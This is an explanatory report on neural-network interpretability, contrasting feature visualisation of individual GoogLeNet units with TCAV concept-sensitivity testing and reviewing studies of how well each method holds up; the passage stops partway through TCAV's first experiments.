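# What a neural network's features mean, and how sensitive its output is to named concepts

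## The two questions and the terms they need

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "zebra". For more than a decade, the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose millions of constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled photographs. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but they can't tell from them why the network labelled a given photograph "zebra". Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that looks for explanations a person can follow.

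Two people studying the same zebra classifier may have different questions about it. One has picked a unit, a single small component in the middle of the network that gives high values for some photographs and low values for others, and wants to know what it detects. It might detect stripes, manes, dry grass, or something that has no name. The other person has no particular unit in mind and wants to know whether stripes matter to the label, that is, whether the score for "zebra" would go up if the network's internal state shifted a little towards "striped".

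Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Even if the unit detects stripes, the later part of the network may give its value a large weight, almost none, or a negative one in computing the zebra score. Other units may also carry information about stripes, so stripes may have a large effect on the score even if this unit has none. Likewise, showing that stripes strongly raise the zebra score does not establish what the first person's unit detects, which may be grass. The effect could come from one stripe-detecting unit, or from small contributions by several hundred units, none of which a person would call a stripe detector.

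Each question got a well-known method in November 2017. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, addressed the first by generating images that drive a chosen unit to high values, to show what the unit responds to. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) addressed the second with a method named Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Its main example was the zebra and its stripes. The paper was released as a preprint that month and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Each group thanked members of the other in its acknowledgements, and Kim and colleagues used image-generating code from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

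### GoogLeNet and ImageNet

Both groups demonstrated their methods on the same network, GoogLeNet, and Kim and colleagues also used a successor, Inception V3. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built GoogLeNet for that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It won the classification task. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, after the "Inception module", the block of operations that the network repeats. It has 22 layers with weights. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers, and its output is 1,000 scores, one for each class of object.

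The photographs came from ImageNet, which sorts images into categories taken from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014. The challenge used 1,000 of these categories, chosen so that none is a subcategory of another, and gave each photograph a single label for the classification task.

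That single label matters for the second question. A training photograph of a zebra is labelled "zebra", with nothing about stripes, grass or the number of legs. GoogLeNet had no training label for "striped", so if it computes anything about stripes, it does so as a by-product of learning to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Kim and colleagues tested the network with concepts that included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among its class labels.

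GoogLeNet was also a good network for asking the first question. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a follow-up to the Distill article, uses it because its units "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and adds that the cause was still under investigation. Other networks may be harder to interpret.

### Layers, units and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer and computes new ones. Interpretability work on GoogLeNet mostly treats each of its nine Inception modules as one layer and labels them from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, just before the final scores. The "middle of the network" in the zebra example would be around mixed4c.

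A unit (many authors write "neuron") is the smallest working part of a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The final number is the unit's activation for that input. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same unit, with the same weights, at every position of a grid laid over the image. The layer mixed4c has 512 units and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so one photograph produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations there. A channel is the grid of 196 activations that one unit produces, so people use "unit" and "channel" almost interchangeably. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the whole layer as a cube, with the image's two dimensions along two sides and the channels stacked along the third.

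An activation vector is a list of activations, and researchers construct it in two ways. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), also from Distill, takes one grid position at a time, which gives a vector of 512 numbers for mixed4c. Kim and colleagues flatten the entire cube into a single vector, which has 100,352 numbers for the same layer.

Once activations form a vector, it makes sense to speak of directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A miniature layer with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the layer have three units, let some photograph produce the activation vector (2, 1, 5), and let the direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how strongly the photograph activates the direction, multiply the two entry by entry and add:

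2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2

The third unit has the largest activation of the three and contributes nothing, because this direction ignores it.

### Logits, gradients and probes

The 1,000 scores at GoogLeNet's output are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the logit as the evidence for a class and the probability as the likelihood of the class given the evidence.

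A class's probability can change even when its logit does not. With only two classes, a zebra logit of 5 and a horse logit of 3 give "zebra" a probability of about 88 per cent. If the horse logit drops to 1, the probability of "zebra" rises to about 98 per cent, though the evidence for a zebra has not changed. TCAV uses the logit, which better shows whether stripes count in favour of "zebra" rather than against "horse".

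A gradient is a list of rates of change. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to a layer's activations has one entry for each activation, and the entry gives how fast the logit would rise if that activation went up by a tiny amount while the others stayed put. Suppose that in the three-unit layer the gradient is (0.5, −0.25, 1). Then the rate at which the logit changes along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is

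0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

which is close to nothing. Change the middle entry of the gradient from −0.25 to −0.5 and the rate becomes −0.1, so that moving further along the direction now lowers the zebra logit. The photograph's activation along the direction is 2 in both cases. That is the gap between the two questions in its smallest form. The activation depends on the photograph and on the layers up to this one, whereas the gradient depends on what the rest of the network does with the result. For most layers the gradient also differs from one photograph to the next, because the later stages are not simple weighted sums. GoogLeNet's mixed5b is an exception, since the path from there to the logits is linear.

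Both 2017 methods use gradients. Feature visualisation takes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels and uses it to alter an image step by step until the activation is high. TCAV takes the gradient of a logit with respect to the activations of a middle layer, and does not alter the image.

TCAV also needs a direction that stands for "striped", which it gets from a linear classifier, one of the simplest tools for sorting things into two groups. The classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Inputs whose total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The weights, read as a vector, are perpendicular to that boundary and point towards the yes side. So the weights of a linear classifier that sorts activation vectors into "striped" and "not striped" give the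 direction TCAV needs. GoogLeNet's last layer works on the same principle, with one set of weights for each of the 1,000 classes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network only to find out what can be read from them. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine to take readings without affecting how it works. Their probes predicted the network's original classes, but they pointed out that other labels could be used to test whether a layer contains information about any given factor.

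A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer, not just whether the information is "present". No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the layer that feeds it, but Alain and Bengio found that probes generally do better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the probe's error rate fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. The raw pixels of a zebra photograph contain all the information about the stripes, but a weighted sum cannot pick it out. A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. If a probe reads "striped" perfectly from mixed4c, later layers can easily get at that information, but the zebra logit may not depend on it.

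### Features and concepts

"Feature" has several meanings. In much of machine learning, a feature is a piece of the input, such as a pixel. The title of the TCAV paper uses the word in this sense, and the paper offers an alternative to methods that score pixels. Alain and Bengio use it for any activation in a layer. This report follows the glossary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defines a feature as a scalar function of the input. In a neural network, that means a direction, and often just a single unit. A feature here is therefore a unit or direction inside the network whose activation we treat as one signal, whether or not anyone can say what it signals.

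People define concepts independently of the network they are studying. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and they specify concepts with descriptions in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues use examples instead, so "striped" means whatever a set of photographs of striped things has in common, in contrast to a set of random photographs. Under either approach, "striped" was a concept before anyone trained GoogLeNet, and it would still be one if the network did not represent it at all.

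Features and concepts are different things, though they are easy to confuse when they match. If a unit is active when a photograph contains a floppy ear, and only then, we might call it "the floppy-ear feature". Doing so infers a meaning from a measurement, and that inference can fail. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so no single concept matches this feature. A concept can also lack a unit of its own and be readable only from a combination of many units.

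### Feature interpretation and concept testing

This report calls the two questions *feature interpretation* and *concept testing*. Feature interpretation starts from a feature, such as unit 55 of mixed4e, and tries to find out what it means. The result may be one concept, several, or a finding that none fits. Concept testing measures how the network responds to a concept named in advance. TCAV's version takes a concept, a class and a layer (such as "striped", "zebra" and mixed4c) and returns a number.

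Feature interpretation produces concepts as outputs, while concept testing takes them as inputs. This wording comes from Peng and colleagues, who use it to sort the successes and failures of sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for language models, but it fits the two methods from 2017 equally well. In feature interpretation, human judgement enters at the end, when a person looks at a set of images and decides that they show stripes. Concept testing needs a person to decide at the start that stripes are worth testing for and to collect photographs that represent them. If the network relies on dry grass to recognise zebras, a test for stripes will not reveal this, so someone has to think of testing for grass.

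## Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation makes pictures that maximise a unit's activation. It goes back to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Much of the later research, including *Feature Visualization*, tried to make these pictures understandable to people.

### From noise to a picture

The first step is to choose the objective, which is the number to maximise. For a single feature, the objective can be the activation of one unit at one grid position, or the average activation of the whole channel. For an entire layer, it can be the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations. This is the DeepDream objective, and it brings out whatever the layer as a whole responds to. For a class, the objective can be the logit or the probability.

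Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their images. For classes, they preferred optimising the logit to optimising the probability because it gave better-looking images. This may be because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, or because the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

The starting image is random noise. A program runs it through the network, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, and changes each pixel slightly:

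new image = old image + step size × gradient

The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated the step 2,560 times using Adam, a common variant of this rule that adapts the step size for each number separately.

### Noise and how to suppress it

If the program does only this, the result is usually an image that activates the unit very strongly but is full of high-frequency noise (fine, meaningless patterns that change from one pixel to the next). Something of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear if the optimisation runs for long enough, but the noise dominates.

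Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand what causes the noise, but they thought it comes partly from two operations that shrink the grid from layer to layer. Strided convolution skips positions, for example by applying a unit only at every second one, and pooling replaces a small patch of activations with a single number. Both produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the program adds these patterns to the image at every step. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer.

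The remedy, called regularisation, is to restrict which images the optimisation can reach. The three main families of methods each change the resulting image differently.

Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. The program subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image a little after each step. These methods also weaken the edges of real objects, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels too. A blur that preserves edges reduces the problem slightly.

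Random transformations alter the image slightly before each step. In the 2017 article, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small shift, such as a curve or a patch of fur, over patterns that must line up exactly with the pixel grid. Even small transformations were very effective. However, the picture will probably understate any real sensitivity the unit has to exact position or angle.

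Learned priors are the strongest of the three. A second network, trained to generate realistic images, supplies the candidates, and the optimisation searches only among those. The resulting pictures look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts of them reflect what the unit responds to. If the picture shows a dog's face with two eyes, the unit may respond to eyes, or the generator may have added them because dogs in its training images had eyes.

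Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with preconditioning. They described the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, rescaled so that each frequency had equal energy, and separated colours that usually vary together. This leaves the maxima of the objective unchanged but alters the direction of steepest ascent, so the optimisation may end at a different maximum. The pictures got much better and developed faster. The researchers couldn't tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser, though it seemed to reduce the noise when they switched everything else off.

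### Optimised images and dataset examples

A much simpler way to find images that activate a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. Researchers call these dataset examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert placed them at the most restrictive end of the range of regularisation, because searching a dataset limits the results to existing photographs.

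Their main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Suppose a unit's strongest photographs all show zebras standing in dry grass. The unit could respond to stripes, to grass or to the outline of a four-legged animal, and the photographs alone can't show which. An image optimised from noise contains grass only if grass raises the activation or the regulariser adds it. The strength of the regulariser matters because a stronger one makes the images more realistic, but also brings back more of the correlations found in real photographs, such as zebras with grass.

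Optimisation is also more flexible. A researcher can ask how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, which a fixed set of photographs may not show.

Dataset examples can show several kinds of input that activate the same unit, whereas optimisation tends to give one extreme picture. They also cover the whole range of activations, including the moderate ones that make up most of a unit's activity.

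To get more variety from optimisation, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards them for being different. For each image they computed a table, the Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of channels *i* and *j* in the layer:

G(i, j) = sum over all grid positions of (activation of i × activation of j)

The table records which channels are active together but not where in the image, so it describes texture and style better than layout. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. Similar tables lower the objective, so maximising it favours images that differ from one another.

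Unit 143 of mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. Ordinary optimisation produced a picture with two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. So neither the eyes nor the shape of the head was necessary, and the pictures had mostly fur texture in common. If the unit detects fur texture, it should also be active for photographs of things that look like fur but aren't part of a dog's head. The dataset examples broadly fit this prediction and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

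The spoon image is the most informative, since it has fur-like texture without a dog. Still, this was a judgement by eye from a handful of pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that the diversity term can make images differ in unnatural ways and introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes.

### Polysemantic units and semantic dictionaries

A unit's pictures sometimes look different but share an obvious idea. The pictures for unit 9 of mixed5a show several types of ball, so "ball" seems a fair name for it. Unit 55 of mixed4e, the unit for cats and cars mentioned earlier, is harder to name. With the diversity term, its pictures also show foxes. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

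A polysemantic unit is hard to interpret for two reasons. A single optimised image may show only one of its meanings, so someone who saw only the cat picture would call unit 55 a cat detector. Even someone who knows all its meanings can't tell from a high activation whether the photograph contains a cat or a car.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded from examples like this that units may not be the right pieces to interpret. The method doesn't depend on units, because the objective can be the activation along any direction in a layer. When they tried random directions, many seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did. Some combinations of units behaved as one would hope; for example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. But the researchers admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether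 especially meaningful ones exist.

In the next year's follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used feature visualisations to describe single photographs, in what they called a semantic dictionary. They built one for a given position in a photograph by sorting the activations of all the units there from highest to lowest and putting each unit's visualisation next to its activation. The reader sees a picture of fur instead of "unit 143 has a high activation". For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the list includes pictures that resemble floppy ears, a dog's snout and fur. They used pictures because a word can leave out some of what a feature detects. They also combined the dictionary with channel attribution, which estimates how much each channel contributed to the output.

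A semantic dictionary depends on the assumption that a unit means the same thing in every photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues gave three reasons to believe this of many units in GoogLeNet. They made the pictures without a learned prior, so the content came from the unit's own response. They looked at photographs across the whole range of activations. They also used diverse visualisations to search for other kinds of input that would activate the unit. However, they found many units without a clear meaning, including polysemantic ones. For these they suggested showing several pictures per unit, or rewriting the dictionary using directions that are easier to interpret.

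### Making good a claim about meaning

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) were the first to try hard to disprove a single interpretation. Their paper, *Curve Detectors*, studies ten units in GoogLeNet's mixed3b that seem to detect curves, each at its own orientation. They chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and partly because the units are only a few layers from the pixels. Most of the detailed work was on one unit, number 379.

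Cammarata, Goh and colleagues separated four claims that "this unit detects curves" can mean, and no single experiment could support all four. The first is that the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies them (causality). The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality). The third is that it has no important second function (purity), and the fourth is that the ten units together cover all orientations (family).

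Feature visualisation gave evidence for causality and purity. Optimisation produced curves every time, even with the diversity term, when a polysemantic unit like the cat-and-car one would probably have produced something else. But these images only show what activates a unit most strongly. A unit might respond to something quite different at lower activations, so the researchers then examined photographs.

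Unit 379 was active in 11 per cent of cases. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues arranged photographs by the unit's activation. Photographs with the strongest activations showed curves like the visualisation, and those with weaker activations showed curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Photographs with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no curve at all. The most negative totals (before the unit replaces them with zero) came from curves pointing more than 45 degrees away from the visualised orientation.

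Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so the team checked whether it was a clock detector. Each unit in the previous layer contributes exactly its activation multiplied by its connecting weight. Pictures of these contributions showed that the curved lines in the clocks had activated the unit.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, and nearly all the images that strongly activated the unit were curves. But strong activations are rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves would fall among the far more common cases where the unit was weakly active or inactive. To allow for this, the team weighted each activation level by its size and by how often it occurs. On that measure,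 curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's activity.

The team attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit by accident. In some cases, their contribution pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the pictures come from the same network whose behaviour is in question, so they are weaker evidence than a second person's labels would have been.

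The last experiments changed the input directly. As the team rotated natural images, each of the ten units' activation peaked smoothly around one orientation, and the next unit's activation rose as the previous one's fell. The team also drew thousands of artificial shapes, which gave them the most control over the input. Simple drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and filling made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner off. This is good evidence that the unit doesn't respond to just any shape with the right orientation.

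The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations, so it is a fragile detector even if it is a real one. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network computes curves and rebuilt that part as an artificial network of their own.

Few interpretations of a unit have this much evidence behind them. The work took months instead of the week the team had expected, even though the target was unusually favourable because it could be drawn by varying two numbers, which is not possible for fur or floppy ears. Units are harder to name even one layer later. Unit 406 of mixed4a looks like an upward-facing curve detector with odd extra responses, but the dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues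 accepted that whether to call it a curve or a cup detector is a judgement call.

They nevertheless thought that a visualisation and some dataset examples together are usually strong evidence of what a unit does, and that they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new photographs will activate that unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, nine that produced very high activations and nine that produced very low ones. Between them were two photographs, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. The references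 were either optimised images, made with the 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants were right in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. So the optimised images helped, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

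A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ordering. With the full set of references the gap was wider, at 72 per cent against 91, and with a single high-activation image it was about 65 against 73. People who knew neural networks did no better than people who didn't. It also made little difference whether the channels were random or hand-picked for being easy to interpret. This answers a common suspicion that published visualisations look good only because researchers selected them.

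One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but their test doesn't address the main argument for optimised images, which is that they help separate what a unit responds to from what usually appears alongside it. If a unit responds to fur, and fur nearly always appears with a dog, someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects dogs will still pick the right photograph most of the time. The test would reveal the mistake only if it included photographs that show fur without a dog, or a dog without visible fur.

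Reviewers and audiences raised doubts of this kind, and most of the same team ran another study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). This time participants saw two copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. They had to choose the copy with the higher activation, which should be easier for someone who knows which part of the photograph matters.

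The study had 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials. People chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with optimised images, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, mixed sets, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. With no references, they chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gave 63 per cent. The two lead authors took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

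Photographs did no better than optimised images in this test, but optimised images didn't show the special advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had claimed for them either. One limit of the test is that a square of fixed size will often cover the fur and the eye together.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the first task again to test 767 units across nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

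They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the two choices from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and the corresponding point at the low end, instead of using the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. People's accuracy fell nearly to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with photographs, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic images. For most units, people learn little from extreme examples of any kind about behaviour even slightly below the extreme. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had spent most of their effort on unit 379 studying that lower range.

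These experiments also examine units one at a time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged that this assumes a network stores its features in single units. If it stores them in combinations of units instead, many single units have no simple meaning for a picture to convey, and people would do badly however good the pictures were.

### Whether the network processes the pictures like photographs

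People might fail to understand a visualisation even if it is faithful. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests, without human viewers, whether a visualisation activates the same units as the photographs it is supposed to explain. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a co-author.

They used an unaltered GoogLeNet and studied its final class units, because it is known what those should respond to. For every layer, they measured the correlation between the activations from two images, scaled so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Then they compared the visualisation of each class with photographs of that class.

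The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that a visualisation of "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as much as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza do. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accepted that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in the early layers, where units respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers whose units respond to parts of objects.

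The result is a serious problem for pictures of classes, but it applies less directly to a unit such as 379, which has only a few layers before it and whose pictures Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked against photographs and drawings. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its performance on photographs hardly changes.

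Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general theoretical argument. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, and assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, giving the images with the highest and lowest activations along with both values. Always guessing the midpoint of those values for a new image will never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting *f* from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves so differently on other images that the prediction must fail badly for at least one of the two units. Nor can any method guarantee to tell from the visualisations whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

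A toy case makes this less surprising. Take images of just two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two units that compute weighted sums:

f = 0.9 × first pixel + 0.1 × second pixel

g = 0.1 × first pixel + 0.9 × second pixel

Both *f* and *g* reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualisations are identical. For the image (1, 0), however, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives 0.1. Among the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues list, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow full prediction of their output.

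The proof shows that a unit's extreme images can't guarantee a correct reading of its behaviour without other knowledge of the network. It doesn't show that all trained units are as hard to interpret as the worst case, and the 82 per cent in the first human experiment would be hard to explain if they were. The proof also assumes one image at each extreme, whereas careful users look at diverse visualisations and at photographs from the whole range.

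The two sides are closer than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never be enough by itself. A year later, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues accepted that adversarial images can fool features, but argued that it can be useful to think of a feature as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one. Geirhos and colleagues call the visualisations a useful tool. They recommend using them to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

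The disagreement is about how far a quick look can be trusted. For the curve units, months of testing confirmed the first impression. The human experiments, which sampled units at random, suggest that first impressions of most units are less reliable. This may be partly because a single unit is often the wrong thing to visualise. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features spread over many units, to the early layers of GoogLeNet, including the curve detectors. Gorton found that at least some units that had made no sense on their own contribute to features that do make sense.

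## Testing with concept activation vectors

If a network represents "striped" across many units, examining them one by one may never reveal the concept. TCAV avoids this problem because the analyst needs only examples of the concept and doesn't have to know which units represent it.

### From photographs to a score

The analyst first collects two sets of photographs, one showing the concept (for stripes, this could be striped fabrics, fences and shirts) and the other chosen at random. The sets can be small, and Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one experiment. The photographs don't have to come from the training data, and the network stays unchanged.

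Next, the analyst chooses a layer, runs both sets of photographs through the network and records the layer's activation vector for each photograph. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the concept photographs' vectors from the random photographs' vectors. The classifier's weight vector, which is normal to its decision boundary, is scaled to length 1 to give the concept activation vector (CAV).

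The analyst now turns to photographs of zebras. For each one, the conceptual sensitivity is

sensitivity = gradient of the zebra logit · CAV

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding, as in the three-unit layer earlier. The formal definition is the limit of

(logit after moving the activations a distance ε along the CAV − original logit) / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. The TCAV score summarises the whole class:

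TCAV score = zebra photographs with positive sensitivity / all zebra photographs

The score lies between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph.

### What a count of signs can show

Suppose five zebra photographs have these invented sensitivities:

+0.9, +0.1, +0.2, +0.4, −3.0

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, but their mean is −0.28. The score suggests that stripes favour "zebra", while the mean suggests that they count against it. Both are correct, since the score measures how often a small step towards stripes raises the logit, and the mean measures how fast the logit changes on average.

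The score therefore doesn't measure how strong an effect is. If the four positive sensitivities were all 0.001, the score would still be 0.8. A score of 0.5 could mean that stripes hardly matter, or that they strongly raise the logit for half the photographs and strongly lower it for the other half. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept with no effect on any photograph gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the logit, because zero doesn't count as positive.

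Counting signs also has advantages. The result doesn't depend on the length of the CAV or the size of a layer's activations, and one extreme photograph can't dominate it. Kim and colleagues chose to count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they noted that a different score could account for the size of the sensitivities. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses such a score, the mean sensitivity, which would be −0.28 here. Reporting both scores would at least alert readers to a case like this one.

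### The significance test

A classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of photographs, so even a meaningless set produces a CAV and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They used a two-sided t-test, which checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5, in either direction, by more than the variation between runs would explain. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With their two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

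The test removed some implausible results. In mixed4a, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

With 500 runs, however, very small differences can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. The mean is then more than four standard errors from 0.5, which is highly significant, although a score of 0.52 is close to neutral.

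Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on pairs that should be unrelated, such as colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". TCAV found a significant effect in every GoogLeNet layer they tested. They attributed this to the t-test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary, and replaced the t-test with a permutation test. The permutation test shuffles the labels of the concept photographs, trains vectors on the shuffled labels, and counts how often these meaningless vectors give a score as extreme as the real one.

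The permutation test, combined with a different sensitivity measure, reduced the false positives to zero after correction for multiple testing. When Pfau and colleagues kept TCAV's sensitivities and changed only the test, the false-positive rate for sharks fell from 100 to 60 per cent before correction, so the t-test was only part of the problem. The exact rates are in some doubt because nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks. But a test that rules out no pairs, even those chosen to be unrelated, gives little protection against false positives.

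### Relative CAVs

The second set of photographs can show a related concept instead of being random. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, which makes them hard to compare. For a relative CAV, the analyst trains the classifier to separate one concept from the other. With more than two concepts, the second set can combine all the others. For striped textures, for example, it can contain dotted and meshed ones.

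Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. A high relative score for "striped" shows that the zebra logit rises as the activations move away from the other textures and towards stripes, but not that the logit would rise if a plain surface became striped.

### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched their intended concepts by visualising them and using them to sort photographs. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. This fits the concept, but it also shows that a CAV reflects whatever its examples have in common, including the clothes CEOs wear in photographs.

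TCAV gave several expected results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3: stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives. This agreed with an earlier DeepDream picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached.

Other results pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", as earlier work on that class had suggested. The networks must have learned these associations from their training photographs. The effect of race grew stronger towards the final layers, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

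Agreement with expectations is weak evidence, because a method that is wrong in a plausible way would also agree with them. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test in which they knew roughly the right answer. They wrote a caption on each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and used a noise level to set how often the caption was wrong. At zero, every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom, and at 0.3 a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one in 30 per cent of the pictures.

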